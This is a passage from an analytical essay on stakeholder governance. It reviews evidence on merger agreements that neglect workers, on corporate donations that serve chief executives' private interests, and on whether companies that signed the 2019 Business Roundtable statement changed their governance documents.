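| | Private equity sales, 2000–2019 | Large sales, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median premium for shareholders | 25% | 31% |
| Median extra payments to the executive team | $8 million | $46 million |
| Buyer committed to keep the chief executive | 27% | 32% |
| At least one outside director kept a board seat | 16% | 26% |
| Any promise to limit layoffs | 3% | 2% |
| Promise to limit layoffs that employees could enforce | 0% | 0% |

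The premium is the amount by which the sale price exceeded the share price before news of the deal. Premiums in the large sales totaled about $200 billion.

The extra payments to executives included severance, bonuses and cash for stock awards that the executives had not yet earned the right to keep. Some of this money was due under contracts signed years before. But in more than 40 percent of the sales in each study, companies changed their executives' pay arrangements in connection with the deal.

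Executives and directors also received money for their own shares. The studies count this money as a gain from the sale, but their figures appear to include the full price of the shares rather than just the premium, which overstates the gain. At CDW, a technology retailer, the executives' reported gain was $1.45 billion, more than the premium on the entire company could have been. The extra payments are a better measure of what executives obtained for themselves.

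Employees got much less. About two thirds of the private equity agreements promised to maintain pay and benefits, usually for a year, but only for workers the buyer chose to keep. Only 6 percent of the agreements let the intended beneficiaries enforce such promises. Limits on layoffs were even rarer. The buyer of NCO promised to keep 25 particular employees, but they could not have gone to court if it had fired them.

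Towns got slightly better terms on paper. Eight percent of the private equity agreements promised to keep the company's headquarters where it was, and 4 percent promised to continue local investment or charitable giving. Heinz's buyers made both promises to Pittsburgh, but keeping the headquarters there did not prevent layoffs. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

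Suppliers, creditors and the environment received no protection in any of the 110 sales. Customers received it once, when the buyer of Gevity HR agreed to respect its privacy policy.

The directors in the large sales almost certainly knew that workers' jobs were at risk. Bebchuk and colleagues found signs of coming job cuts in company statements or press reports for 91 of the 122 deals. Many of these were only hints, such as an email to staff about a "thoughtful integration planning process". Others were explicit. While Chevron was buying Noble Energy, Chevron's chief executive acknowledged that some of the savings would come from cutting the workforce, and the company then laid off about a quarter of Noble's former employees.

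No agreement in the pandemic study promised a specified payment to workers who lost their jobs. This is perhaps the most telling result, because severance pay leaves the buyer free to reorganize the company. Severance would also have been cheap. If the buyers had gone on to dismiss a tenth of the 650,000 employees and paid each of them $20,000, the total would have been $1.3 billion, which is less than 1 percent of the shareholders' premiums and less than a fifth of the executives' $7.3 billion in extra payments.

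Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) similarly find, in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals*, that companies that consider employees and communities in everyday business almost never do so when they are bought or sold. Their main example is Twitter, which had adopted many stakeholder goals before its board accepted Elon Musk's high cash offer.

### Could something else explain the missing protections?

Rival bidders can push up a price without much help from the board, so high premiums don't prove that directors fought hard for shareholders. In each study, another bidder made an offer in a little over 40 percent of sales. But competition doesn't explain why workers got so little, because a board running an auction can require every bidder to accept the same severance terms and let them compete on price.

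Directors might have worried that shareholders would vote against a lower price. To check this, Bebchuk and colleagues picked out 30 private equity sales with premiums above 25 percent in which holders of more than 70 percent of all shares had voted in favor. Those boards could almost certainly have accepted a slightly lower price without losing the vote. Only two of the 30 agreements contained anything for stakeholders. One was NCO's promise to 25 people, and the other was a promise to keep a headquarters in place for a year "to the extent commercially reasonable".

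Delaware law is a more serious problem for the pandemic study. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once directors have decided to sell a company, they must seek the highest price for its shareholders. A director who traded part of the price for job guarantees could expect a lawsuit. The study found the same general lack of protections in a separate check of sales to which this rule did not apply, but most of its sample comes from Delaware, where the law discourages such protections.

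The private equity sales are better evidence on this point. Courts in six of the 17 states had expressly rejected the *Revlon* rule, and those states account for 58 of the 110 sales. Directors there were about as free to protect stakeholders as American law allows, yet 95 percent of their agreements put no limit on layoffs.

Directors may have protected stakeholders informally, by selling to a buyer they trusted or accepting a private assurance that a factory would stay open. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that such assurances are worth much, because most of the people who received them will have left, and those who stay will be working for the buyer. Executives seem to have doubted informal assurances too, since they had their own payments put in writing.

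The possibility that workers already had some protection is harder to dismiss. A union contract or an existing severance plan may survive a sale, and a merger agreement need not repeat it. The authors reply that lawmakers passed constituency statutes because they thought such contracts were not enough. That is a fair criticism of the statutes, but it doesn't show how badly workers did. Comparing layoffs and severance pay after sales in states with and without the statutes would be a better test than reading the merger agreements alone.

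A sale is also unusual because managers who are selling no longer need their staff to turn up next year. Gadinis and Miazad (2021), in *A Test of Stakeholder Governance*, interviewed chief executives, general counsels and other leaders of large companies known for their attention to stakeholders. They concluded that these companies consulted stakeholders more often during the pandemic, on questions central to the business. Bebchuk and colleagues object that this conclusion relies on executives' own accounts. Even if those accounts are accurate, leaders who consult workers while they need them can still disregard their interests when selling the company.

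This is especially damaging to Shleifer and Summers's theory that workers commit themselves to a company because they trust its managers to honor unwritten promises, which matter most in a takeover. If managers routinely neglect workers in a sale, workers have little reason to trust them in the first place, and the case for letting managers veto takeovers is weaker.

### Signs that the statutes changed something

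Constituency statutes may have affected companies that nobody was trying to buy. In a 2016 study, Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk treated the laws as a natural experiment, comparing companies before and after their states adopted a statute and using companies in other states as a benchmark. Companies covered by a new statute went on to produce more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Flammer and Kacperczyk attribute this to attention to stakeholders, which they argue encourages employees to experiment.

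But states were passing several kinds of antitakeover law in the same years, and managers who are less afraid of a takeover may spend more on research that takes a decade to pay off, whatever they think of their employees. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed in 2018 that the results of several studies based on state takeover laws changed substantially once they accounted for other laws, court rulings and companies' existing defenses. The patents may therefore support Savitt and Kovvali's argument that boards need room to plan for the long term. They are weaker evidence that directors used the statutes to look after stakeholders, and they are compatible with merger agreements that offer workers nothing.

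### Bids that never became sales

The sales evidence comes closest to supporting the claim that stakeholder pledges are empty, one of three claims that critics treat as one. The law let directors protect stakeholders, and in the later sales directors had often heard their peers promise to do so, but they hardly ever used their bargaining power to do it. This is an imperfect test of the pledges, because a statute that permits directors to protect stakeholders is not a promise that they will. The evidence has almost no bearing on whether social spending serves managers, because the executives in these studies made their money by selling the company.

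It also doesn't show that stakeholder language keeps managers in their jobs. Every board in both samples agreed to sell, and buyers committed to keep the chief executive in only about three in ten sales. Failing to use a power to protect workers is different from using it to protect one's own job. A manager who uses a constituency statute to keep her job turns bids away, and if she succeeds, her company never appears in a study of completed sales.

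Bebchuk and colleagues argue that directors' concern for workers probably wasn't stopping many sales. If directors had often turned down private equity buyers for that reason, other directors with the same concern should have sold on condition that the workers were protected, but almost none did.

The argument works when a sale creates enough value to share, but not when most of the buyer's profit would come from cutting jobs, because a buyer who had to guarantee those jobs would have no reason to go ahead. Still, directors who cared about workers should have met both kinds of buyer over twenty years, and there is little trace of such directors in 110 agreements. That is a reason to be suspicious when a board says it is rejecting a high bid for the sake of its employees. To show that such a board was protecting itself, researchers would have to study the rejected bids, including the prices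 offered, the reasons the directors gave, and what later happened to the managers and the workforce.

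## Corporate donations and the private interests of chief executives

Managers seldom reveal why they turn down a bid, but charitable gifts are better documented. Records can show the amount and the recipient, and researchers can often find out whether the chief executive sits on the recipient's board. They can also check whether executives give away less of the company's money when giving costs them more personally. A 2003 American tax law unrelated to charity raised that personal cost.

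### How a tax cut made giving more expensive

The law cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 35 percent to 15 percent. Consider a chief executive who owns 5 percent of her company's shares. If the company gives away a dollar that it would otherwise have paid out as dividends, she loses 5 cents before tax. At the old rate she would have kept 3.25 of those 5 cents, and at the new rate she would have kept 4.25. The gift therefore costs her 3.25 cents before the tax cut and 4.25 cents after it, about 31 percent more, though the charity still receives a dollar. (Companies can deduct gifts from their taxable income, which lowers both figures in the same proportion.)

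An executive who gives purely to increase profits has no reason to change her giving when the tax rate changes. A gift that brings in $1.10 for each dollar spent is worth making at either rate, and one that brings in 90 cents is worth making at neither. But an executive who gives because she enjoys it should give less, since her share of the cost goes up while her pleasure stays the same.

In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013) used the tax cut to find out which kind of executive is more common. They treat the enjoyment of giving as a private benefit of control, like the use of a company jet. In their view, even an executive who cares a great deal about the poor may give too much, because other shareholders pay 95 percent of the bill.

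The tax cut came largely as a surprise, so executives had little time to adjust their shareholdings beforehand. The economists Raj Chetty and Emmanuel Saez had already found that dividends surged after the cut. They thought that executives with a larger after-tax stake had given up pet projects and paid out the money instead, but nobody had checked whether spending on such projects fell.

### Why moderate owners should react most

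Cheng and colleagues did not expect executives with the most shares to cut back the most. Suppose that a dollar of company giving brings an executive as much satisfaction as 4 cents of her own money. Whether she makes the gift depends on her stake:

| Executive's stake | Cost to her of a $1 gift at 35% tax | Cost to her at 15% tax | Does she give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.325 cents | 0.425 cents | Before and after |
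| 5% | 3.25 cents | 4.25 cents | Only before |
| 20% | 13 cents | 17 cents | Never |

The tax hardly matters to the executive with the smallest stake because she pays so little of the gift's cost, while the one with the largest stake would pay so much that she never made the gift. In this example, only executives who own between about 4.7 and 6.2 percent of the company change their decision. In the researchers' model, executives can reduce their giving gradually, so more of them react, but those with mid-sized stakes still react the most.

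The model weighs a dollar paid out to shareholders against the executive's pleasure in spending it on good works. The weight she puts on the payout is

*a* × (1 − *t*) × (1 + *m*),

where *a* is her stake, *t* is the tax rate on dividends, and *m* is how closely shareholders monitor her. A lower tax rate, a larger stake and closer monitoring all push her in the same direction.

The prediction about moderate owners is useful because few other explanations lead to the same prediction. A recession or a stricter rating firm might lower every company's social rating in 2003, or lower it more at companies whose executives own more shares, but it is harder to think of an event that would mainly affect companies whose executives own a moderate stake.

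### What happened to social ratings

Cheng and colleagues measured good works with KLD ratings, an early form of ESG score (a rating firm's grade of a company's environmental, social and governance record). KLD's analysts listed each company's strengths and concerns, and the researchers subtracted concerns from strengths in five areas: community, diversity, employees, environment and products. They left out governance because it is too closely related to executives' shareholdings.

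These ratings cover much more than donations. Among roughly 100 large companies whose giving is well documented, an extra rating point was associated with about 7 percent more in donations, but year-to-year changes in a company's rating were only weakly related to changes in its giving. The researchers also cite Apple to show how quickly the ratings respond. Its score reached 6 earlier in the 1990s and fell to 1 in 1996, a drop they link to Steve Jobs's return and his decision to end the company's social programs. Jobs did not take charge until 1997, so the example does little to support their point.

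The sample was 503 companies that were in the S&P 500 in 2001 or 2002. The researchers sorted them into thirds by the combined stake of their top five executives and examined changes within each company from 1999 to 2006, allowing for different trends among large and small companies.

The average score fell from 0.66 in the four years before the tax cut to 0.33 in the four years that began with it. By the end of 2004, scores in the middle-ownership third of companies had fallen by 0.32 points more than in the low-ownership third and 0.49 points more than in the high-ownership third. A 0.32-point gap means that roughly one company in three lost an extra strength or gained an extra concern. By the end of 2006, the gap with the high-ownership third had widened to 0.64 points, while the gap with the low-ownership third had shrunk to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

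The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test for each of the eight years before 2003, as if the tax cut had happened in that year. It was weaker in their most cautious comparison, which set the average for the two years before the cut against the average for the two years starting in 2003. The middle third still declined more than the low owners, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

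The ownership figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the middle third of companies, executives together held only about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the stock, so the 5 percent stake in the earlier example would be very high. If the five executives at a typical company held a combined 0.3 percent, a $1 million gift cost them $1,950 in total before the tax cut and $2,550 after it. That $600 difference seems too small to explain why five wealthy people would drop a $1 million program.

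At the typical high-ownership company, the stake was 2.1 percent, so the cost of the same gift to the executives rose from $13,650 to $17,850. According to the theory, these executives had little waste left to cut, even though other shareholders paid about 98 percent of the cost.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict where the response should peak, because nobody can observe how much executives enjoy giving. That makes their hypothesis easier to satisfy, since a peak at either 0.3 percent or 5 percent would fit. The drop among middle owners is evidence that something other than a general trend was happening in 2003, but it would be more convincing if the executives had more money at stake.

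### Companies where shareholders narrowly won a vote

The model also predicts that executives will spend less on good works when shareholders monitor them more closely. Companies with strong and weak monitoring differ in many other ways, so Cheng and colleagues looked at close votes on shareholder proposals, which are resolutions a shareholder submits for a vote at the annual meeting. Whether a proposal gets 50.5 or 49.5 percent of the vote is close to luck, so companies where one narrowly passes are probably much like those where one narrowly fails.

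They collected 5,262 proposals about corporate governance from 1997 to 2011 and excluded those about executive pay, leaving 3,853. Of these, 157 came within one percentage point of half the vote. The votes aren't binding, but boards that ignore a majority risk a campaign to remove them. Earlier research by Vicente Cuñat and others had found that narrow wins made companies considerably more likely to adopt the change, and made shareholders more likely to propose others.

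In the year after the vote, social ratings grew about 0.6 points less at companies where proposals narrowly passed than at companies where they narrowly failed. The estimate ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8 depending on which votes count as close. Most of the close votes were between 2008 and 2011, when shareholders were unusually angry, so the effect may be smaller in calmer years.

Proposals to limit executive pay seem to have had the opposite effect. Ratings rose after these proposals narrowly passed, though the estimate is imprecise. Executives who lose some pay may make up for it with other benefits, including the pleasure of giving.

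About half of the close votes concerned formal governance provisions, mostly takeover defenses, so the test is relevant to Cespa and Cestone's theory that managers court activists when they are in danger of losing their jobs. If the theory is right, a chief executive who has just lost her poison pill should become more generous to stakeholders. The estimate for these proposals instead suggests slower growth in ratings, but it is too imprecise to refute the theory.

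The vote test also does not establish why managers were spending the money. Cheng and colleagues point out that a manager who has narrowly survived a challenge might spend more on employees and other stakeholders to fend off the next one. Ratings would then grow faster where proposals failed, which is what they found. In that case the spending would be a form of entrenchment rather than a perk that managers enjoyed because oversight was weak.

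### Ten years of revision

In their 2013 draft, Cheng, Hong and Shue concluded that the last dollar companies spend on good works results from agency problems. They began the final article, published under the same title in 2023, by acknowledging that the evidence on this question is mixed. They also replaced "goodness" with the more neutral "responsibility" and added a finding that companies with moderate executive ownership rose in value relative to the others after the tax cut.

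Lower social ratings don't prove that the spending cut was wasteful, because an executive who keeps more of each dividend might also cut useful spending, such as training that takes ten years to show a benefit. If most of the cuts had been of that kind, shareholders should have lost money, but the firms rose in value. The same executives may also have given up bad acquisitions and other perks, so the rise doesn't measure what the good works had cost.

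Shareholders' gains also don't measure the effects on everyone else. In a *Paper Spotlight* for the Society for Financial Studies, the editor Andrew Ellul writes that the article by Cheng and colleagues considers whether richer shareholders could use their own money to make up for their companies' reduced social efforts. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this was unlikely in the case they studied. Some of what shareholders had been losing before the tax cut may have gone to people who needed it more.

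### Which charities received the money

Social ratings reflect emissions and staffing policies as well as donations. In *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, Masulis and Reza (2015) studied donations directly, using Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006. They found that companies were more likely to give, and gave more, when their chief executive had more connections to charities, and that they gave less when their chief executive owned more of the company's shares.

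About two thirds of the companies gave to charities the chief executive was affiliated with, for example as a trustee or adviser. On average, these gifts cost the company more than all her perks combined, including use of the corporate jet. They were about as large as the cash severance the company had promised her.

Some of these connections may be a result of the donations rather than their cause. Charities like to recruit trustees whose companies give generously, so a chief executive may have joined a hospital's board because her company was already a donor. Recruitment doesn't as easily explain Masulis and Reza's further finding that companies gave less to these charities when the chief executive's financial interests were closer to shareholders', since a hospital's wish to recruit her shouldn't depend on how many shares she owns.

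Investors seem to have disliked such gifts. When companies first disclosed "charity awards", donations connected with their own officers and directors, their share prices fell an average of 0.87 percent over three days, relative to expectations. Investors may have been reacting less to the gifts than to what the gifts suggested about management.

Masulis and Reza also estimated how much an extra dollar of cash adds to a company's market value. Investors value cash less when they expect managers to waste it. If a company's giving rose from the median to the 75th percentile, each extra dollar of cash added 8.1 cents less to its market value. This reduction was more than twice as large where the board was not independent.

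After the tax cut, each $1 million reduction in giving came with an increase in dividends of at least $6.4 million. Lower giving accounts for only $1 million of that increase, so executives who cut their giving were probably cutting other things too. This fits the idea that generosity with company money is part of a wider habit. It also means that researchers can easily blame donations for losses that have other causes.

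The finding most closely related to entrenchment concerns independent directors, who supervise the chief executive. Masulis and Reza compared the causes that companies supported with these directors' charitable interests and found an overlap of 69 percent. If a company gives to a director's favorite museum, that director may be less inclined to question the chief executive's pay or results. But large companies and wealthy directors both tend to support universities, hospitals and the arts, so there would be considerable overlap even if companies weren't trying to please their directors.

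Chief executives also received more excess pay, meaning pay beyond what the company's circumstances would predict, when company gifts went to causes associated with directors. This suggests that gifts can make a board more lenient. But boards decide more than pay, and a director who approves a generous bonus may still be willing to fire the chief executive after two years of terrible results.

### Donors who avoid lenders

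A company's charitable budget is usually too small to matter much to its shareholders. In a follow-up paper, *Private Benefits of Corporate Philanthropy and Distortions to Corporate Financing and Investment*, Masulis and Reza (2022) argue that shareholders lose more from what executives do to protect that budget.

Their reasoning starts from Michael Jensen's idea about companies with spare cash. Banks examine a company's spending before lending to it, and loan contracts often require the company to maintain certain financial ratios. An executive who enjoys giving away company money would rather avoid these checks and conditions, so she borrows less. She then has to pay for both the gifts and new factories from the company's earnings, and some of the factories don't get built.

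The typical company in the sample raised about 33.5 cents of outside money for every dollar its own cash fell short. A company at the 90th percentile of giving raised about 7.5 cents less than one at the median. The typical company also issued about 94 cents of new debt for each dollar it needed, and the amount was nearly 11 cents lower for the same difference in giving. Both effects were concentrated in companies with many takeover defenses, weak boards or little competition. Investment in buildings and equipment was about 1 percent lower at the more generous companies.

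For a company of the sample's average size, with $13.67 billion in assets, moving from the median to the 90th percentile would mean raising annual donations from about $100,000 to about $11 million. That is too little to change the finances of such a large company much, so if the link is real, giving must be a sign of a manager who avoids scrutiny in general. Masulis and Reza treat it as a rough measure of all sorts of self-serving behavior. But giving could also be an innocent sign of plentiful cash, since companies with more cash give more and have less need to borrow. The researchers allowed for each year's cash flow, but this may not capture how financially comfortable a company is.

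They tried to rule out such explanations in several ways. After a hedge fund bought a large stake in a company, giving fell and more of the company's cash flow went into investment, so the fund wasn't just cutting every kind of spending. Advertising might also win goodwill, but companies that advertised more did not invest less. Companies that gave more by matching their employees' donations did not invest less either. Employees choose the charities for matching grants, so the chief executive has little chance to favor her own.

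Companies reduced their giving after the 2003 tax cut, and those reductions were associated with more investment and outside financing. But among companies that had been giving before 2003, the link between giving and investment was statistically significant only after the tax cut. If generous executives had always avoided lenders, the link should also have appeared earlier, when giving cost them less.

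Masulis and Reza also found stronger effects after 2003 where chief executives owned more of the company. Cheng and colleagues' theory implies that executives with large stakes should have little left to cut. The studies use different measures and cutoffs for ownership, so an executive with a large stake in one study may count as a moderate owner in the other. Still, both used the same tax cut to support an agency explanation while expecting different executives to respond.

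Finally, the follow-up found that share prices reacted badly when companies with large charitable contributions announced acquisitions, particularly if those companies were poorly governed. In an earlier summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Private Benefits and Corporate Investment and Financing Decisions*, Masulis and Reza wrote that the poor reactions came mainly from acquisitions that were paid for in cash or were outside the company's usual business. Paying in cash lets managers avoid outside investors, and unrelated acquisitions make it harder to compare the company's results with earlier years.

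### Disaster relief and well-run companies

Liang and Vansteenkiste (2025), in *Disaster Relief, Inc.*, studied how share prices reacted to 1,162 announcements of donations after natural disasters, made by listed companies around the world between 2006 and 2018. On average, prices fell by 0.06 percent relative to expectations. Because the companies were large, this small drop came to $26.2 million. The average gift was only $1.5 million, about one seventeenth of that, so investors were presumably worried about more than the money given away.

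The average combines very different reactions to different disasters. Share prices rose after companies announced donations for disasters that caused great damage, killed many people and led to a surge in web searches, but fell after donations for smaller, little-known ones. Donating companies also later had greater customer awareness, faster domestic sales growth and better analyst recommendations.

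Companies choose when to give, and a company that expects a good year may give more. To account for this, Liang and Vansteenkiste compared earthquakes that struck early in a company's financial year with those that struck late. Companies set charitable budgets in advance, so they are more likely to respond to an early earthquake, while there is still money left. The date of an earthquake is unrelated to how well a company is run, so the comparison helps to separate the effect of giving from the circumstances of the companies that give.

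Investors preferred gifts of goods and services to gifts of cash, and gifts made directly by the company to those made through a corporate foundation. They reacted worse to gifts from poorly governed companies. These reactions are consistent with investors suspecting that executives direct money to causes of their own, since it is easier to steer cash to a friend's charity than goods such as bottled water.

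In *How to get shareholders on board with corporate philanthropy*, Vansteenkiste told UNSW that companies should take a strategic approach to giving. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to please its shareholders, but following it would send corporate money to the disasters that already get the most attention. A village flooded during a busy news week would get less, though its need might be just as great.

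Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog (*Socially responsible firms*, 2016) challenge the agency view more directly. Using data from around the world, they found that well-governed companies did more social activity. If such activity were mainly a way for managers to indulge themselves, badly governed companies should do more of it. They define well-governed companies as those without much spare cash, where executives' pay depends on performance, the law protects small shareholders, and insiders' voting power is close to their share of the profits. Companies with more social activity were also worth more, and takeover defenses and similar protections did less harm to their value.

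The last of these results resembles what Surroca and colleagues later found in the United States and Britain. It is also hard to reconcile with the close votes, in which better governance was followed by slower growth in social ratings. Gillan, Koch and Starks reviewed this literature in *Firms and Social Responsibility* (2020) and found that researchers still disagreed about how companies' social records relate to their governance and value.

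### How both sets of findings could be right

Much of the disagreement may come from the difference between average and marginal spending. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on good works. The first $6 million attracts staff and customers and earns more than it costs, and the last $4 million goes to projects that only the chief executive likes. The company may be worth more than a competitor that spends nothing, but its shareholders would still gain if the chief executive cut the last $4 million. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests concern only the last dollars spent, while Ferrell and colleagues compare companies' overall records.

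A well-governed company might do more of what is profitable and less of what isn't, so its total could be higher or lower than a badly governed company's. Comparisons between countries also reflect differences in law and custom that a vote at a single American company doesn't change.

Masulis and Reza suggest another answer, that donations differ from other social spending. A safer factory or better parental leave may help the company, and the chief executive gets little personal credit for it. A donation to her old university helps the company much less, and she can choose the recipient. As evidence, they found that companies that donated more before the financial crisis underperformed the stock market during it, whereas earlier research had found that social activity in general protected companies in the crisis by building trust. They would remove donations from social ratings.

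That can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues found signs of an agency problem in ratings that covered employees, products and pollution, with donations playing only a small part. Matching grants for employees' gifts and donations after famous disasters don't seem to hurt shareholders on average. Who chooses the recipient probably matters more than whether the money counts as a donation. If thousands of employees choose, or the cause is a well-known earthquake, the chief executive has less room to pursue her own interests.

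American companies don't have to report every gift, so researchers can't properly test whether donations serve chief executives' private interests. Masulis and Reza relied on a directory compiled from foundations' tax filings and companies' own announcements, and they could trace gifts to the chief executive's charities in detail only for the 100 largest companies from 2004. They propose that regulators require companies to disclose gifts to charities connected with insiders. Such a rule would let shareholders question these gifts, and a chief executive whose gifts are good for business would lose very little by it.

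## The 2019 Business Roundtable statement and what signing companies changed on paper

On August 19, 2019, the chief executives of 181 American companies signed the Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, promising to deliver value to all their stakeholders. Unlike a donation, which at least requires a company to spend money, a public pledge may be cheap talk, the economists' term for a statement that has no consequences for the speaker if it is false. Researchers have since read hundreds of company documents to find out whether the executives meant to change anything.

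The Business Roundtable, which issued the Statement, has lobbied for big companies in Washington since the early 1970s. It has published its views on corporate governance since 1978 and has twice changed its position on what companies are for.

### From one duty to five commitments

In its early decades, the Business Roundtable told companies to consider the needs of all their stakeholders. Its *Statement on Corporate Governance* (1997) replaced that advice with shareholder primacy. The Roundtable now said that directors and managers had a "paramount duty" to stockholders, and that other groups mattered because treating them well would benefit stockholders in the long run. It rejected balancing stockholders' interests against everyone else's because it thought this would leave a board "with no criterion for resolving conflicts". Jensen made much the same objection four years later.

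Chief executives put shareholders first in 1997 largely because they were worried about hostile takeovers, according to the Business Roundtable's *Five Years On* (2024), an essay for the Statement's fifth anniversary. This fits poorly with the theory that managers who fear takeovers turn to stakeholders, although Thyssen's managers had the same worry that year and turned to the steel towns. The essay doesn't explain the American executives' reasoning, but they may have hoped that satisfied shareholders would be less willing to sell to a raider.

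The Business Roundtable (2019) announced the new text in a press release whose subtitle began "Updated Statement Moves Away from Shareholder Primacy". The Statement contains five commitments:

- to meet or exceed customers' expectations;
- to pay employees fairly, provide important benefits and training, and foster diversity and inclusion;
- to deal fairly and ethically with suppliers;
- to respect the people in local communities and protect the environment;
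- to generate long-term value for shareholders, with transparency and "effective engagement".

It sets no amounts or deadlines, and it gives no guidance for cases where these groups want different things.

*Purpose of a Corporation*, the Business Roundtable's website introduction to the Statement, acknowledged that many Americans were struggling and warned that people would raise "legitimate questions about the role of large employers" if companies failed to recognize the need for inclusive growth. The executives also urged leading investors to support companies that invest in their employees and communities. A newspaper advertisement, the Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), included a reassurance missing from the website. It said that boards "have fiduciary duties to their shareholders", meaning legal duties to act in shareholders' interests, and must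 remain committed to them.

The Statement might mean that companies should look after stakeholders whenever this benefits shareholders in the long run, a view lawyers call enlightened shareholder value. Or it might mean that companies should sometimes help stakeholders at shareholders' expense. Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that the wording doesn't settle which reading is right. The 1997 text had already endorsed enlightened shareholder value, so on the first reading very little had changed.

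Six days after the announcement, the Roundtable answered its critics in a Q&A titled *Redefined Purpose of a Corporation*. One question was what a company would do if a stakeholder's interests conflicted with shareholders' interests. The Roundtable replied that interests may compete in the short term but are "inseparable in the long term". If that were true, the Statement would give managers no new excuse for failing shareholders, and stakeholders would gain nothing they could not get from a company that served its shareholders' long-term interests.

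### How people reacted

Most of the press treated the Statement as a turning point. The *Wall Street Journal* called it a "major philosophical shift", and Reuters called it a bombshell. Colin Mayer, who defends stakeholder governance, found it profoundly significant. The Roundtable collected favorable commentary on its website.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, commended the Roundtable, as did the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (2019), a coalition of more than 300 institutional investors with over $500 billion. But the World Resources Institute, an environmental group, called the Statement's approach to sustainability insufficient and outdated in *With New Business Roundtable Statement, Are 200 CEOs Stuck in Yesterday's Corporate Sustainability?* (2019).

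The Council of Institutional Investors (2019), an association of pension funds, endowments and foundations with about $4 trillion in assets, criticized the statement the same day. "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one," it wrote. The Council agreed that companies must respect stakeholders to do well in the long run, but objected that the Roundtable was working to reduce shareholders' rights without proposing any way for other groups to hold managers to account. It worried that stakeholder governance could hide poor management.

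The council's director, Ken Bertsch, went further in Activistmonitor's *Business Roundtable's revised principles draw kudos and skepticism* (2019), saying he thought the Statement was "intended to fend off accountability to shareholders". In the same article, Matteo Tonello of the Conference Board, a business research group, called the Statement meaningful but acknowledged the danger. He said it would be hard to judge managers on non-financial performance because people didn't yet agree on how to measure it.

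Martin Lipton's law firm, Wachtell Lipton, replied to the council the next day in a memo, *Stakeholder Corporate Governance* (2019). The firm called the council's position misguided and said that leaving stakeholders' protection to government regulation would lead to "state corporatism or socialism". A leading adviser to managements was now openly promoting stakeholder governance as a substitute for regulation, the second danger Bebchuk and Tallarita identified, though the memo doesn't show that this influenced any legislator.

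Other law firms were more concerned with what their clients might have promised. Sullivan & Cromwell insisted in *Business Roundtable Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation Proposes New Paradigm* that nobody should read the Statement as inconsistent with directors' fiduciary duties. Ropes & Gray said in *Business Roundtable Broadens Scope of a Corporation's Purpose to Include Other Stakeholders* (2019) that it might encourage shareholder proposals on environmental and social questions.

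### Who approved the decision to sign

Boards normally vote on a company's most important decisions, such as a large acquisition or a change of strategy. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, therefore asked whether boards had voted on the Statement. They looked for the public relations offices of the 184 companies that had joined by December 2019, found addresses for 173, and wrote to ask who had decided to join.

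At 47 of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, the chief executive had approved the decision to sign without a board vote. Two of the 47 mentioned that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did so. At the remaining company, the board had approved the decision.

Nearly three quarters of the companies didn't answer, and the researchers assume that these were no more likely to have held a vote than those that did. That seems reasonable, since saying that its board had voted would have made a company look good. If a tenth of all the boards had approved and the 48 companies that answered were a random sample, the chance of finding at most one approval among them would be only about 4 percent.

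Bebchuk and Tallarita think that the chief executives saw nothing in the Statement important enough to need a board vote, not that they were defying their boards. Randi Val Morrison of the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and other governance staff, disputed their skeptical tone. Morrison (2020), in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose*, pointed to the low response rate and argued that boards had no reason to vote because the executives were only restating principles they had held for years. Both sides therefore agree that signing was not supposed to change much, but they disagree about whether the public had reason to expect more.

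### Six hundred documents

Two years after the signing, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for changes in the companies' own rules and reports. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed at the start and were still independent, which together were worth more than $15 trillion. They left out three signatories that other companies had bought in 2020. One was Noble Energy, where layoffs followed its sale to Chevron, another signatory.

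The study compares two hypotheses. According to the "commitment" hypothesis, the executives meant to treat stakeholders better, so their companies should have started writing stakeholders' interests into the documents that guide directors. According to the "PR" hypothesis, the executives wanted to improve their image and ward off regulation, so their companies should have carried on as before.

Corporate governance guidelines are the best place to look for changes, because boards usually approve them themselves and revise them often, and most include a sentence or two on whom directors should serve. Of the 128 companies, 105 updated their guidelines in the two years after signing, but only nine of those changed the language about purpose. Apple revised its guidelines on the Statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about making sure that "the long-term interests of the shareholders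 are being served".

The study reports its results separately for companies with seats on the Roundtable's board, other very large companies, and the rest. Added together, they look like this:

| What the guidelines told directors at the end of the two years | Companies |
|---|---|
| Serve shareholders | 73 |
| Serve shareholders, and consider stakeholders as a means to that end | 25 |
| Serve "the company", without naming any group | 11 |
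| Serve stakeholders, possibly as an end in itself | 7 |
| Nothing specific about purpose | 12 |

Even the seven companies in the stakeholder group are doubtful, because the researchers counted any wording that could be read as stakeholder-oriented. Two of them, Cummins and International Paper, already had this language before 2019, and both are incorporated in states with constituency statutes.

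Some of the 73 are doubtful cases too. American Express wanted directors to represent all shareholders rather than "special interest groups or constituencies of shareholders", which is a warning against factions among investors and has little to do with workers. Johnson & Johnson's guidelines open by citing its old "Credo", which lists duties to patients, employees and communities, but the researchers classed the company under shareholder primacy because a later passage ties directors' judgment to shareholders' long-term interests. A stricter reader might move several companies out of the top row. That would add little support for the commitment hypothesis, since the companies had mostly used the same words before they signed.

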